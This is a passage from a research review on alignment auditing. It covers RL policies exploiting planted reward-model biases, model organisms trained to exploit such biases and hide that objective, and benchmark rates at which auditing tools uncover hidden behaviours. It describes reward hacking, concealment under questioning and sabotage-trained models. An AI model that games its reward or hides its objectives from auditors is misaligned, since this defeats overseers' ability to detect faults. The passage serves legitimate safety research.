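| Instructions | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Tone | – | Never |
| Medical | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical | Format | – | Never |

The policy did not find the bias in two of the eight settings. The researchers think the favoured behaviour was too rare for training to reinforce, because a policy seldom ends an instruction-following task with a blessing or writes a medical answer in a rigid template. They expect the policy would have found both biases with longer training, but did not test this. The judge was just as biased in these two settings as in the other six, so the absence of odd behaviour in a policy is poor evidence that its reward has no quirk.

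The odds ratio in the table compares how often good and poor answers had the feature during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones had it, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.11, giving a ratio of about 2.3. Biases with a low ratio generally took longer to exploit. This may be because a feature that is more common in good answers spreads along with them, even before the bonus has much influence.

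The pattern is less firm than the paper suggests. With a bonus of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the lexical bias in the medical task had a lower ratio than the format bias in the instruction task (0.79 against 0.88), yet the policy exploited it earlier (step 133 against step 316). The same reversal appeared with a bonus of 1.0. The ratio may predict the order in which a policy exploits biases better within one task than across tasks.

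Exploiting the bonus also reduced the policy's real ability. Training with the clean judge alone raised its score on a medical benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

Wang, Hao and colleagues then gave the logs of the six exploited runs to automated auditors, which could see the prompts, answers, rubrics and combined scores, but not the two parts of the score. The best auditor, an agent that could choose which training steps to compare and run its own statistics, detected exploitation in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps, missed three of the six runs.

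The agent could date the start of a problem accurately and still misidentify the problem. One version placed the start of self-praise in the medical task at step 459, one step from the reference, but described the problem as a formatting template. The main results count only the dates. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test doesn't measure how often the auditors would raise a false alarm.

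### Fifty-two invented biases

CHERRL's auditors had the whole training history, but an auditor of a finished policy has to infer from the policy what its training rewarded. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested this kind of audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit reward model biases and to hide that it did so, then asked teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it.

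Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it. ("Model organism" is the field's name for a model that researchers have deliberately given a known fault.) Their training had three stages:

1. They fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. The biases are invented. They include a liking for chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places and film recommendations.
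2. They sampled several answers to each prompt, counted how many of the biases each answer exploited, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as preference pairs for DPO. They held out five biases by removing every example in which one of them applied.
3. They used DPO again to train the model not to reveal its objective under questioning.

After the second stage, the model also exploited the five held-out biases more often, although no preference pair had rewarded them. It could have learned about those five only from the documents, so the preference training had strengthened a general tendency to do whatever the documents described reward models as favouring. An auditor who notices the chocolate bias has found one effect of this tendency, but has to identify the tendency itself to win the game.

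Three of the four teams in the original game succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools that revealed the objective. Automated auditors allow many more attempts. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that solved the same game in 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42%. If runs were independent, four would include at least one success 43% of the time, so the remaining difficulty may lie largely in recognising the right answer among the wrong ones. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. But the researchers used this game to develop the agent as well as test it, so these rates may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model.

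Some methods that use only outputs did work on the original model. One has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and another has it continue a third-person description of an assistant that behaves strangely. Concealment training had covered only the model's replies as an assistant, so these requests bypassed it. In the original study, 1.2% of samples from the first method and 11.4% from the second revealed information about reward model biases. At 11.4%, ten samples have a 70% chance of containing at least one revealing text, which the auditor still has to notice.

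Both methods essentially failed on the replica after concealment training, when Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues sampled 100 times with each. This is weak evidence about the first method, because a true rate of 1.2% would produce no revealing sample in about 30% of such tests. For the second, the difference from 11.4% is far too large to be chance. Two models with the same planted objective can therefore differ greatly in how much their outputs reveal about it.

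The researchers then examined the replica with a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on the ordinary Llama model. One feature was active both when the model exploited many different biases and on the documents that described them. In the original Llama, this feature responds mainly to chemistry, technology and machine learning, so its usual label would not have suggested a link to reward models. The researchers already knew what they were looking for when they found it among the 20 most active features on prompts from their own training data. They did not run an auditing game and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

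Some methods need a model's next-token scores but not its weights. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that a fine-tuned model and its base model give to every possible next token in ordinary web text, then lists the tokens that fine-tuning raises most often. On models with planted biases, one pass found tokens related to roughly a third of the biases, without any prompts aimed at them. A related token is only a clue to the bias. A language model that had a description of the planted training decided which tokens were relevant, and an auditor without that description would have to guess what the list meant. The method also requires the base model, which an outside auditor may not have.

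### Success rates by type of access

In the largest comparison so far, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, deference to mistaken users or a bias towards Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour with either documents about it or example conversations that displayed it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

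| Access | Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | None | 35.5% |
| Outputs | Other ways of sampling text, which the agent operated itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Outputs | Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Outputs | Writing the user's message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Outputs | Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
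| Outputs | Transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Internals | Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed only the model's outputs, but they required more control over the model than a chat window gives. Most of their advantage came on models trained on documents. Having the model continue raw text succeeded on 86.6% of runs against document-trained models with the milder concealment training, probably because those models had learned about their behaviour in that format.

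Whether internal access helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On document-trained models with milder concealment training, five internal tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, the tools made almost no difference. After stronger concealment training, which also penalised revealing replies, the tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

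A tool that lowers success must be misleading the agent or taking up its time, so these figures depend on the agent as well as on the access it was given. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the agent then pursued. For a model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder produced features about competitive programming, but the agent didn't connect them to the cheating. The agent also neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could continue raw text without a helper, it never did. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note that more capable agents may make better use of the tools.

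Whether internal access or prompting worked better depended on the model. For one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one run out of 16 with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped. Having the model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 15 runs out of 16, because the invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

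*AuditBench* did not let the agent search the training data, which had been a key tool in Anthropic's earlier test. It was also generous in allowing ten guesses per run with no penalty for wrong ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did check for false accusations. A person working with an automated auditor examined five models, identified the three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared the other two. But the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so this test was easier than the auditing game.

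### Whether planted biases resemble natural ones

We can generalize from these success rates to natural quirks only if planted ones are about as hard to find, and there is good reason to think that many are easier. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned on a single topic or behaviour. They ran each model and its base model on random web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. This difference alone revealed the topic of the training, even though the text was unrelated to it. An agent with this information identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only prompt the models, and specific details over 30 times as well.

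The researchers suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cakes in every context. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. A reward model learns its quirks from tens of thousands of varied comparisons, so it may have no such constant tendency.

The wording of training documents can also make a planted fact easier to find. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues planted false facts in a model through documents, and found that asking the model whether it had any "surprising beliefs" was an effective way to uncover them. They attribute this to quirks of the documents, and advise against describing a planted fact as surprising. This shortcut would not work for a bias that a reward model picked up by accident.

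Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection more directly by planting the same quirk in several ways. The quirks were false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods on two small models of about one billion parameters, and adjusted the training until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. Any remaining difference in how easily auditors found a quirk should then come mainly from the method used to plant it.

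The most natural method rewrote part of the original preference data for OLMo 2, one of these models, so that the model picked up the quirk during ordinary preference training. This method nearly always produced one of the two versions whose quirks were hardest to detect with activation oracles or steering. Quirks were also harder to find in models that had learned them only by imitating the answers of a model with the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly.

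Mixing in unrelated data, which had removed most of the trace in Minder and colleagues' study, made quirks harder for activation oracles to find in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and it made no difference in the other four. The training method that hid a quirk best depended on the quirk, the base model and the auditing tool.

Planting a bias can even make it harder to find, because crude fine-tuning damages the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 models from the submarine study and its companions using the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of the network into the tokens they would predict. The lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). In a second collection, the published models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and had lost some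 of their ability to chat. When the researchers planted the same decision rules again with DPO, the models recovered much of that ability, and the lens improved most on those that recovered most. Since the 19 models carry three different quirks, differences between the quirks may explain some of the first correlation. Still, a method that fails on a badly damaged model might work on an undamaged one.

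The strength of a planted bias also affects how soon it is exploited. CHERRL's usual bonus was worth half the rubric scale, probably far more than most natural quirks. Cutting the bonus from 1.0 to 0.3 delayed exploitation of the lexical bias in the medical task from step 70 to step 133. A much weaker bias might go unexploited throughout an ordinary training run, but a longer run or a direct search could still find it.

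Planted biases also have short descriptions, because researchers wrote them before planting the biases. A natural quirk could depend on a mixture of features that no sentence captures, and an auditor who must name the bias to pass would then fail however good the tools were. Every base model also has quirks that nobody planted. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues did not remove these, so an agent that reported one would fail the test even though the quirk was real.

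All of the comparisons between ways of planting biases used language models that write text, not reward models. The closest thing to a natural bias planted in a reward model is the preference for the word "AI" that Hahm and colleagues' reward model picked up from comparisons between one policy's responses. Training versions of that model with different shares of those response comparisons, then running an automatic search for quirks on each, would show how strong such a bias must be for the search to find it.
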